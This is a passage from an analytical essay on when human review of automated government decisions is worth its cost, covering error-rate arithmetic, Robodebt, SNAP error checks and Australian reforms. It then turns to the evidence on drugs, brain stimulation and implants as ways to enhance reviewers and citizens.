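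The audit could not establish what caused these gaps. The vendor did not reveal how its platform matched and ranked candidates. The agency had not recorded which search terms its staff typed, which candidates the platform left out or why staff chose the people they did. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, which may have explained some of the difference. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they had never registered, whether searches had excluded them or whether someone had removed them.

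This is a clear case of unwitting opacity. Saving the search terms would have taken very little effort, and it would have helped the auditor separate the effect of the staff's choices from the platform's. The audit is good evidence that examining a whole process can uncover unfairness that the totals don't show. It also suggests that an agency needs to decide what to record years before anyone asks for the records.

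### A hearing for the person refused

The main objection to relying on these forms of review is that they give no hearing to the person the office has wrongly refused. The Barcelona audit may lead to fairer shortlists, but it did not get any of the rejected women an interview. A council could justify its program with strong evidence, win a public vote and pass every audit, and still count a stranger's wages against one claimant, whose case would make up only a tiny fraction of the error rate in the auditor's report.

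Green wants agencies to show that individual review works before they rely on it, but he does not propose to abolish it. Examining the process can also help people who never complain. Once the council discovers that its program links wages by name and year of birth, it can search its logs for every claim the rule affected and reopen them all.

But the council may not discover the rule until a claimant insists that she has never worked for the employer in question. Danaher cites a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that would let her challenge the decision. An agency would have to tell people when an algorithm had singled them out, let them examine the evidence and logic it had used, and allow them to appeal to an impartial adjudicator such as a court. With good records, the adjudicator could check her account against the log instead of weighing it against a score. If the adjudicator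 also had to report the fault to whoever maintains the program, her appeal could help protect other claimants with common names.

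## What human review costs and when it is worth it

The claimant whose file listed a stranger's wages needs someone to spend time on her appeal. How much review an office can afford depends on how much its program really saves and whether reviewers improve the decisions.

### What public bodies have gained from automation

Governments expect automation to make decisions faster, cheaper, more accurate and more consistent. Automation does not always bring all four gains at once, and public bodies have measured some of them poorly.

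The Home Office piloted its two asylum tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. The tool for searching country information saved 37 minutes a case. Decisions passed the department's quality checks about as often with the tools as without them. However, caseworkers logged their own times, and technical specialists read every summary before anyone used it. The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' work, so the department as a whole saved less time.

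Financial savings can be small. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, uses a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. An official then decides whether to pay. DWP told Parliament in a letter that rejecting about 7,000 of these requests had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department would not say whether this was more than the tool had cost. The model also refers claimants aged 35 and over more often than younger ones, although officials are less likely to find those referrals justified.

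The model predicts fairly well and is about three times better than random selection at finding risky requests, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by the NAO, which audits British government spending. But the NAO also reports that about 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million existing claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 a claim. The comparison is loose because the two programmes deal with different payments and the staff have to be paid out of that saving. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that the department should replace its reviewers with software.

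The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases in New York City and simulated the results of letting it choose whom to release. They estimated that it could have cut crime (mainly failure to turn up in court) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. The study was good evidence that judges were misjudging risk, but no judge had used the algorithm, and the gain from adopting one depends on what judges do with it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. It also cites an analysis that rated the evidence from 22 observational studies as weak because more than half of them had a serious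 risk of bias.

People and software can be more accurate together than either is alone. When a defendant never answers a lawsuit, a court may grant a default judgment, but someone should first check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI tool did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, and reviewers who had the tool generally did better than the tool alone. They caught most of its mistakes, probably partly because they could check its recommendations against the documents themselves.

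Consistency used to be the safest of the four claims, because a program that applies written rules always gives the same answer to the same facts. Language models have weakened that claim. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, the model behind the asylum tools, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 policy topics. Over five runs with identical settings, 5.4 per cent of the questions changed topic at least once. Eight reasonable setups were almost equally accurate, at 68 to 70 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions got different topics depending on the setup. If an office sorted appeals this way, a technician's wording of the instructions could affect where an appeal went.

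### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one, so a simple sum shows whether she reduces the number of errors. Let e be the share of cases that the program gets wrong, d the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. After she has reviewed everything, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

The first part is the program's errors that she missed, and the second is the errors she introduced. The total is lower than e only if

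**e × d > (1 − e) × f**

Suppose a program decides 100,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each case, correct 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the right ones. They correct 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong decisions but introduce 2,850 new errors among the 95,000 right ones. The review takes 25,000 hours of paid work and raises the number of errors from 5,000 to 5,850.

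These reviewers are not especially careless. They leave 97 per cent of the right decisions alone, but there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low false override rate does a lot of damage. Rearranging the condition gives the error rate above which a reviewer is useful:

e > f ÷ (d + f)

For these reviewers the figure is about 7 per cent. The Los Angeles caseworkers caught few wrong answers and overrode many correct ones, so they would have improved a chatbot's answers to the mostly difficult questions in that study only if more than 58 per cent of the answers were wrong. Without help, the caseworkers themselves got close to that share of the questions wrong.

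As a program improves, human review becomes harder to justify, because there are fewer errors to find and those that remain may be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this with commercial face recognition. Even untrained people noticed many false matches, which supports human review. But at stricter settings, the software made fewer false matches and people caught a smaller share of them, presumably because the faces it still confused looked more alike.

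Suppose that the error rate in the example falls from 5 to 2 per cent, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls with it from 40 to 25 per cent. Review would then do more harm than good if reviewers wrongly changed more than about one right decision in 196, compared with about one in 48 before. An office that upgrades its program but keeps its old review procedure could therefore make its decisions worse even if everyone works as carefully as before.

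### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An office can avoid much of this harm by reviewing only the cases where the program is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the program gives each decision a confidence score, and the 10,000 least certain cases contain 3,000 of the 5,000 errors. The same reviewers would correct 1,200 of those errors and make 210 of the 7,000 right decisions wrong.

| | No review | Review all 100,000 | Review the 10,000 least certain |
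|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | None | 25,000 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 0 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | 2,850 | 210 |
| Errors at the end | 5,000 | 5,850 | 4,010 |

The reviewers are no better than before, but the program is wrong in 30 per cent of the cases they see, well above their threshold of 7 per cent. It is wrong in about 2 per cent of the other 90,000 cases, so reviewing those would do more harm than good. If an hour of the reviewers' work costs £30, the office pays about £76 for each error it avoids, which is cheap if the error would have cost someone a month's rent.

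All this depends on confidence scores that pick out the doubtful cases. Yorke tested a rule that sends an output to a human if its score is below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs, depending on how the model was set up. For an office with 100,000 cases and 15 minutes for each review, checking the flagged outputs would take between 225 and 10,250 hours. In the setup that flagged the fewest outputs, the rule did little to pick out errors, as the unflagged outputs were 68.7 per cent accurate, compared with 68.5 per cent for all outputs.

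That setup asked the model to reason before answering, so the score may have come from a word in the reasoning instead of the answer. A better procedure might do well, but a manager who heard only that "uncertain cases go to a human" would not have discovered this flaw. Asking the model several times and trusting answers that agree is not a safe substitute. On 191 questions, all eight setups agreed with each other on a topic but disagreed with the human coders. An office needs to check its scores against cases where it knows the right answer.

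The example also assumes that reviewers do as well on doubtful cases as on others. The program's confidence may be low because the documents contradict each other, which would make the case hard for a person too. If the catch rate in the 10,000 cases were 10 per cent and the false override rate 5 per cent, reviewers would correct 300 errors and introduce 350.

The condition also counts every error equally. If wrongly refusing a benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting one, an office should review refusals more than grants, and it might accept more errors overall in return for fewer wrongful refusals. If a is the average harm of the errors that reviewers correct and b is the average harm of those they introduce, the condition becomes e × d × a > (1 − e) × f × b. In the example, reviewing all 100,000 cases would reduce total harm if a were more than about 1.4 times b, though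 the office would still have to decide whether the reduction was worth 25,000 hours.

This calculation leaves out some reasons for review. A person may want someone to hear her even if the result stays the same, and role-reversibility requires human judgement in the most serious decisions however accurate the software is. Delay counts against review, since a family can go without money while a file waits. Review can also deter fraud. If officials look only at uncertain cases, a dishonest claimant who learns what makes the program confident runs no risk of review. Checking a small random sample of the other cases, as German tax offices do, would restore some of that risk. It would also help the office estimate how often the program is confident but wrong, if the people checking the sample were more thorough than the reviewers in the example.

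Review on request may prevent the most errors per hour, because claimants can supply facts missing from the program's data. Suppose 2,000 people ask for a review, the program was wrong about 800 of them, and the evidence they bring raises the catch rate to 70 per cent. With the same false override rate, reviewers would correct 560 decisions and wrongly overturn 36 in 500 hours. They would avoid about one error per hour, compared with 0.4 for the doubtful cases. But these reviews miss everyone who does not ask, so an office would do well to combine them with checks that it starts itself.

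### Choosing what reviewers look at

American states will soon have a strong reason to choose their checks carefully. From October 2027 they must pay at least 5 per cent of the cost of their benefits under SNAP, the federal food programme, if overpayments and underpayments together reach 6 per cent of the benefits they issue. States can reduce errors by having a second caseworker check a case before they pay. In one state, experienced staff needed less than five minutes to check only a household's income, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check.

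*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit records to simulate different ways of directing these checks. A risk model can rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer must then search for the error. A language model could instead compare the documents with what the caseworker entered and flag discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. It could not flag a job the applicant never mentioned. In a combined approach, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search risky cases that have no flags.

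Of the 27 jurisdictions that began at or above the 6 per cent threshold, the combined approach brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combined approach.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time, and that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The combination stayed cheaper in most places when these figures varied, but it is still unknown whether a language model can find such errors in real SNAP files. The simulated reviewers sometimes missed an error but never introduced one (f was zero), so every check could only help. A tired caseworker who sees a false flag might "correct" a payment that was right,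 and a pilot should measure how often this happens.

A reviewer can also save time by judging only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, have an AI model assess every factor in a decision and then ask a person about a few of them. In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking about a factor is

(relevance)² × (variation in human judgements that the AI does not predict)

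Relevance here means how much a person's judgement helps to predict the outcome beyond what the AI already provides. If a program always rates a claimant's hardship two points too low, the office has little need to ask a person, because it can add two points. A person's view is valuable when the program gives everybody nearly the same rating, even if its ratings are right on average.

Tan and colleagues tried the method on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human judgements on three of ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, predicted a paper's average score almost as well as judgements on all ten. But a language model extracted those judgements from existing reviews, written by people who had considered the whole paper, so no reviewer actually assessed only three aspects. A reviewer who has to assess originality must still read most of the paper, so the method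 may save much less than 70% of the reviewer's time. It looks more promising for benefit claims, where an official could check who lives in a household without recalculating its income.

### Limiting overrides

An office could also let reviewers see every case but limit how many decisions they may change. In the model by Pokharel and colleagues, how readily a caseworker should use her overrides depends on how much their benefits vary between cases. She should hold some back if most would help a little but a few would prevent a disaster, such as a family returning to a violent home, and use them sooner if all would help by similar amounts. The average size of the benefits makes no difference, because doubling every benefit doubles both the value of using an override now and the value of saving it.

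The model assumes that a reviewer can tell how much each override would help. The reviewers in the worked example cannot, since they change 4,850 decisions and are right about only 2,000 of them. If a manager allowed them 2,000 changes and they chose no better than before, they would correct about 825 decisions and spoil about 1,175. The limit would reduce the damage, but the office would still do better with no review. A limit is therefore useful mainly for staff who are good at recognising where an override would help most. Even then, a claimant with a good case may arrive after the overrides have run out.

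Rationing by rank can also be unfair less visibly. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that the relative gap between groups can grow as resources shrink, even if officials treat everyone in the same category alike. Suppose two groups of 200 people need housing, and the top category contains 50 people from the first group and 10 from the second. If there are 400 places, everyone gets one, but if there are only 60, they go to the top category, which is a quarter of the first group and a twentieth of the second. The same could happen with reviewers' time if an office ranked cases by uncertainty and then cut its staff. Claimants about whom the program was confidently wrong would be the first to lose any chance of review. Moon and Guha object to equating efficiency with "doing more with less", and the objection applies here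 because ranking cases well does not make up for having too few reviewers.

### The trap of dividing tasks by strengths

Calculations like these tempt managers to assign each task to people or machines, depending on which does it better. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The idea goes back to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up for air traffic control in 1951. On his list, machines were better at routine and repetitive work, and people were better at improvising. Dividing work this way is attractive because much of the list is still true, but a system that combines people and machines will not necessarily have the strengths of both.

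A system that pairs human reviewers with a program may have the weaknesses of both. The reviewers can slow the program down and make its results less consistent, while its speed leaves them no time to use their knowledge of the case. Automation also means that someone who used to decide cases now watches for rare mistakes, which people do badly, and gradually loses the skill needed to notice them.

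Taking over from an automated system can increase the danger, even though designers usually intend for humans to be able to do so. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted a new navigation system and had switched it to manual. Nobody had told him that this removed safeguards against one helmsman accidentally taking the steering from another. A notice on the screen showed who was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

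Australia's aged care system is a civilian example. Under reforms in November 2025, human assessors visit older people and record their needs, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool then decides how much support each person qualifies for. Fitts's list would divide the work the same way. But according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were put in a lower category, and the assessor could not override the result. The department has received 834 requests for internal review. Not every request is proof of an error, but the design ruled out the reviewer who would have needed the least extra work, the assessor who had just met the person.

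In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that barred people from the loop, but they cited legal scholar Orly Lobel's proposal to bar them where their involvement would add error and bias. The aged care tool came close to such a ban. Given the condition for useful review, a ban might be sensible when errors are rare and officials have no information that the program lacks. Calculating a fixed fee from complete records may qualify, but assessing a frail person's needs almost certainly does not.

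### Robodebt

Removing a human check also proved expensive in Australia. For years, the benefits agency, Centrelink, had compared the earnings people reported with their tax records. Tax records showed income for a whole year, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so when the figures did not match, staff would investigate and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt, a scheme introduced ten years ago, largely dropped these investigations. A program divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned every fortnight. People who could not prove otherwise, often years later, had to repay the difference in benefits.

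Averaging gives wrong results whenever someone's income is uneven. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in ten fortnights of work, then lost her job and received benefits for the other sixteen, truthfully reporting no earnings during that time. The program would assign her A$500 in each of those sixteen fortnights and treat her as having hidden income. People on unemployment benefits often move in and out of work, so the government was using the method on the people it suited least.

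A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful. Santow and Sacher (2026) write that it affected half a million people, caused great distress, contributed to self-harm in some cases, and cost taxpayers about A$2 billion to put right. That is around A$4,000 a person. Even if a proper check of pay records had cost A$200 a case, checking all half a million would have cost A$100 million. The government removed the check to save money, but had to repay much of what it recovered because people had not owed it.

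Human review would have been unusually useful in Robodebt because the program made many errors (high e) and staff could get the payslips that would reveal them (high d). The case does not show that a clerk with 45 seconds and the same averaged figure would have helped. An interpretable model would not have prevented the scandal either, because dividing by 26 is already easy to understand. The error did so much harm because of its scale. An official who misunderstood averaging might have harmed a few hundred people before a colleague noticed. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts Australian legislation, lists a large number of wrong decisions in a short time among the risks of automation.

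The government also moved part of the human work from its own staff to the people who received the debt notices, who had to find old payslips or former employers. This would have appeared as a saving in accounts that covered only Centrelink's wages. A fair estimate of the cost of review should include the time of the people whose cases the agency decides.

### Reform in Australia since Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025) but has not yet introduced one. In 2026 it made the framework one of five priorities for AI safety and asked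 the Attorney-General to lead the work.

Other laws have extended automation. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reports that Parliament passed a bill in August on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. The bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. German law reserves such decisions for officials. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued that the bill would also make it harder to have an automated decision reviewed. If he is right, disabled people will lose review on request in the cases where their own knowledge would be most useful.

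Most proposals to restore human checks have come from outside the government. The Senate passed a private member's bill to let aged care assessors override the Integrated Assessment Tool, but by July the lower house had not passed it. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a general bill. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a parliamentary tracking site, summarises the bill as requiring agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, with stronger controls for high-risk uses, much like Canada's impact levels. The bill would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

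Australians would also find it hard to judge whether any of these systems is worth its cost, because agencies disclose so little. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions, and iTnews reports that only four disclosed doing so. None published its policy on how it uses the technology.

In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the harshest automated penalties for people who break the conditions of their benefits. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government had begun suspending these penalties more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to follow social security policy. The department promised software changes and better staff training. Advocates replied that the department had not shown how it dealt with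 the unfair and unlawful decisions.

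## Cognitive enhancement of citizens and officials

An agency can give its reviewers more time and better records, but they may still lose concentration, misjudge people or fail to follow a model. Citizens who want to know why the agency decided against them have the same limits. Drugs, brain stimulation or implants could raise those limits and so help keep people involved. Danaher argued for such enhancement in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement* (2013). In his 2016 paper on algocracy, he concluded that enhancement alone could not answer the threat from algorithms, but thought it might in combination with human review.

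### Danaher's case for enhancement

Epistemic enhancement is a biomedical intervention meant to improve the capacities people use to gain knowledge, including knowledge of right and wrong. Because the definition depends on the aim, a pill meant to improve these capacities counts even if it doesn't work. Calling something an enhancement also leaves open whether anyone should use it.

Danaher started from a proposal by Klaming and Vedder to improve eyewitnesses' memory of crimes by stimulating their brains with magnetic pulses. Klaming and Vedder argued that everyone benefits when courts convict the right people. Hauskeller replied that the same argument would justify permanent surveillance, which also helps to catch criminals. Danaher wanted a justification that did not pursue one shared interest at the expense of all the others, and he based his on legitimacy.

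On Danaher's mixed account, better results make a procedure more legitimate. Citizens who could take in more information, remember more facts and resist emotional appeals would presumably make better collective decisions. Danaher refers to the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy grows with the number of voters. If each of 101 voters has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If enhancement raised each voter's chance to 60 per cent, the majority's would rise to about 98 per cent.

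A small improvement in each person could therefore matter a great deal, but only if the voters' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same misleading report, extra voters add little. The theorem also does not apply to individual benefit claims, because nobody votes on them. At most it applies to the kind of public vote Green proposes, on whether an agency should use an algorithm.

Enhancement could also improve the procedure itself by helping people understand the state's reasons. Danaher takes an example from the philosopher Machin, in which a government bans private schools and makes parents send their children to the nearest public school. It bases the policy on long technical reports that few parents could follow. Public information campaigns and a free press would help, and Danaher adds that parents with better memories and fewer biases would get more out of both.

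Danaher's most practical example is expert evidence in court. Because jurors cannot easily judge a forensic scientist's methods, they cannot tell whether she is biased, and they tend to defer to her. American judges have to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear, for instance by checking the method's error rate and whether other scientists have reviewed it. Danaher suggests that enhanced judges could learn to do this faster. But he warns that enhancing only the judges would put them further above the jurors, lawyers and defendants and bring epistocracy closer, so enhancement would have to reach everyone who takes part.

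The example assumes that the expert has reasons a more intelligent listener could follow. That is true of most forensic scientists but not of every algorithm.

### Modest and radical enhancement

In his 2016 paper, Danaher borrows the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which brings people up to the present extremes of human ability or slightly beyond, and radical enhancement, which gives them abilities that no human could now have.

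Danaher thinks modest enhancement could narrow the gap between ordinary citizens and experts, which would help counter epistocracy. But he doubts it would do much to narrow the gap between people and algorithms. If the most capable people cannot follow a system that draws on billions of data points, bringing everyone else up to their level would not enable them to follow it either.

Someone who can weigh five factors together has 10 pairs of factors to compare. If a drug doubled her capacity to ten factors, which is far more than any drug does, she would have 45 pairs, still far fewer than the 44,850 in a model with 300 factors.

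A model's size does not always prevent people from understanding it. People understand large systems by summarising them, as when a tax inspector explains a household's bill without reciting the tax code. Whether a model has a short, accurate summary matters more than its size. An ordinary person can usually learn such a summary without taking a drug, and a slightly better memory will not produce one where none exists. Modest enhancement would therefore help only with models whose shortest accurate explanation is slightly too difficult for most people.

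Radical enhancement might remove the limit altogether. Danaher considers replacing the brain with electronic parts and copying a mind onto a computer, both of which he calls highly speculative. Even if they worked, they might not help, because an exact copy of a claimant's mind would understand the benefit model no better than she does. To understand the systems that govern them, she and everyone else might have to join their minds to those systems and to the data passing through them.

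Danaher doubts that individual moral agents would survive if people merged with algorithmic systems and with one another. There might then be no separate persons to whom a state could owe an explanation or a say in its decisions. The merger would end the threat of algocracy, but it would also eliminate the individuals whose participation was worth protecting.

This doubt is not conclusive, since someone might connect part of her mind to a system for some purposes and otherwise remain herself. But a partial connection could move the opacity from the system into her own mind. Suppose an implant gave a caseworker a sudden conviction that a claim was false but no grounds for it. She would be in the same position as Chomanski's Queen Oona, whose accurate verdicts came without reasons, and the claimant would learn no more from her than from an algorithm's score.

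Seth (2024) draws on neuroscience to raise a related worry in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, concluding that such implants raise basic questions about the nature of the conscious self. In a later paper, *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher suggests that enhancement may be essential if people are to keep their current values. That hope seems reasonable for modest enhancement, but it is much harder to sustain for merging with machines, which could threaten one of those values, respect for the individual.

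### What stimulants do for healthy people

The drugs that healthy people most often take to think better are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin for attention deficit disorder), modafinil (a treatment for narcolepsy) and dextroamphetamine. Their use seems to be growing. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14 per cent of respondents said they had taken drugs for this purpose in the past year, up from 5 per cent in 2015.

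Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in people who were not short of sleep. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores usually vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

| Drug | Average effect | Where it helped most |
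|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating information held in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 would lift an average person above about 58 per cent of those who took a placebo, instead of 50 per cent, and an effect of 0.42 would lift her above about 66 per cent. Roberts and colleagues could not get the figures they needed from more than 20 other papers, so the true averages may differ somewhat. For modafinil, however, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) found almost the same average effect, 0.10 across 19 trials.

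Most of these results come from short tests of one ability at a time. A reviewer has to combine several abilities, and an earlier analysis that Roberts and colleagues cite found that stimulants did not improve planning or decision-making.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. It gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. In each session, participants chose items to put in a knapsack, trying to get the highest total value while keeping the weight under a limit. A benefits manager faces a similar problem when she has 40 hours of staff time and must choose which claims to check, given the likely benefit of checking each one and the hours it would take.

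The drugs made people try harder, but they did not do better, as the researchers had expected them to. With methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they had on the hardest with a placebo. They found the best answer about as often as with the placebo, but the value of their knapsacks was slightly lower overall because each move achieved less. Their choices had become more random. Participants whose moves were better than average with the placebo tended to fall below average with a drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above it.

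A trial with forty people, one high dose and one kind of puzzle is a narrow basis for conclusions about office work, but a trial with chess players also found that the drugs made people slower. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017) reports on 39 men who played 15-minute games against a computer program set to match their strength. With modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine, they took longer over their moves and ran out of time more often. Across all 3,059 games, none of the substances improved their results. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players did better with modafinil and methylphenidate than with a placebo.

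The second result excludes the games in which slowness did harm, so it does not show that the drugs make people better at timed chess. It does suggest that they might help someone who has unlimited time, but few officials do. A clerk with 45 seconds for each file is probably like a player who is running out of time.

### Brain stimulation and implants

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak electric current through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often combine it with training, hoping the current will help the brain learn. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults that compared training with real stimulation to the same training with a sham current. Real stimulation improved working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short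 time, by 0.19 standard deviations more than the sham. The benefit was clear on the tasks people had practised, but on other memory tasks it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

An official cannot practise on the claims she will later review, so any improvement would have to carry over from the tasks she practised on. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* finds that a single session of this brain stimulation explains at most 4 per cent of the variation in people's working memory performance, and that ordinary memory training does at least as well.

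Stimulation can also improve one ability at the expense of another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which a current over one part of the brain helped people learn new numerical material but made it harder for them to use that material automatically. A current over another part had the opposite effect. A caseworker who received the first kind of stimulation might learn new benefit rules faster but apply them more slowly.

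Implants are more dramatic but have a different purpose. In November 2026 the American medicines regulator allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, which is large and late-stage, of its brain implant. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the participants will have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. Fine threads record activity in the brain, and software turns it into commands for a computer. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that one man with ALS has typed this way. It adds that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work and that the implant is still experimental.

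These implants restore abilities lost to illness or injury. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor with his mind, and how Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, sees this as a step towards joining people with machines. But a cursor command is a simple message from a brain to a computer. For someone to understand a benefit model through an implant, the computer would have to send reasons to her brain in a form she could grasp, which is a different and much harder problem.

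Safety is another reason not to expect healthy officials to have implants soon. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews complications including wound and nerve damage, and finds the evidence fragmented and the patient groups small. Tu advises against treating any design as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that risk to speak to her family, but a healthy official has much less to gain.

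### Which parts of a review could improve

Enhancement is most likely to help with attention. Watching for rare mistakes takes sustained attention, and methylphenidate has one of its largest effects there. However, the trials tested single doses, so they do not show the effects of taking the drug every working day for a year. Shorter shifts and smaller caseloads might help as much as the drug.

More effort can also lead to more unnecessary changes. In the earlier example, reviewers of 100,000 decisions corrected 40 per cent of 5,000 wrong ones and wrongly changed 3 per cent of 95,000 right ones. If a drug raised the first figure to 50 per cent, they would correct 500 more decisions. If it also made them slightly more erratic and raised the second figure to 3.5 per cent, they would wrongly change 475 more, cancelling almost all of the gain. The reviewers might not notice, since a review that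 Roberts and colleagues cite suggests that people on these drugs can overestimate how well they are doing.

There is much less evidence on bias. Danaher hoped in 2016 that enhancement might reduce officials' unconscious biases, which would preserve the fairness Zarsky expects from automation while keeping a person involved. *Beyond attention* reports that methylphenidate reduced dishonesty in healthy adults, so a drug can apparently change some moral behaviour. But reducing dishonesty may not reduce bias, because a caseworker who is more suspicious of foreign names is usually not lying and may believe she treats everybody alike.

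It is also unclear which feelings a drug should weaken. Danaher's 2013 paper mentions disgust, which some people regard as a guide to right and wrong and others as a distortion. Similarly, a manager who wants to cut spending might call an assessor's pity for a frail man a bias, while the man's daughter would call it good judgement. In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher compares changing how the brain handles moral information with steering people by outside signals, and sees possible political advantages in the former. With either method, someone would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and an agency should not decide this for its own staff.

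Enhancement would do little to give reviewers the private information that helps them catch errors. An officer who had taken a cognitive enhancer would still have to telephone the employer to learn that the wages on a claimant's file belong to another woman.

Drugs might still help people learn rules or study how a model works. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) tested a similar kind of learning by giving 75 students 35 minutes to study four texts on unfamiliar subjects, such as Viking settlements, and an exam the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 points, differences small enough to be due to chance. The drug did not significantly improve recall of facts or answers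 to questions that required students to draw conclusions from the texts.

The experiment had about 25 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. None of these trials required people to understand an algorithm, but this one is the closest to what a citizen would have to do, which is to read an unfamiliar explanation, remember it and reason from it.

### Combining a legal limit with enhancement

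Danaher thought review and enhancement might make up for each other's weaknesses. The law would allow public bodies to use only systems that the most capable people can understand, which would deal with opacity. Enhancement would then spread that ability to everyone else, so that people would not have to depend on an expert elite. He called this perhaps the most viable solution but was not optimistic about it.

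Under the proposal, if the law allows only very simple systems, most people can understand them without enhancement, but agencies may have to give up some accuracy. Allowing systems that are harder to understand preserves more of the accuracy, but citizens then need more enhancement than anyone can offer them.

A rough calculation shows how unequal the two parts are. Suppose people's ability to follow a model is normally distributed, and a drug raises it by 0.21 standard deviations, the average effect of methylphenidate in laboratory tests. This assumption is generous, given the exam results.

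| Ability needed to follow the model | People in 1,000 who can follow it | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
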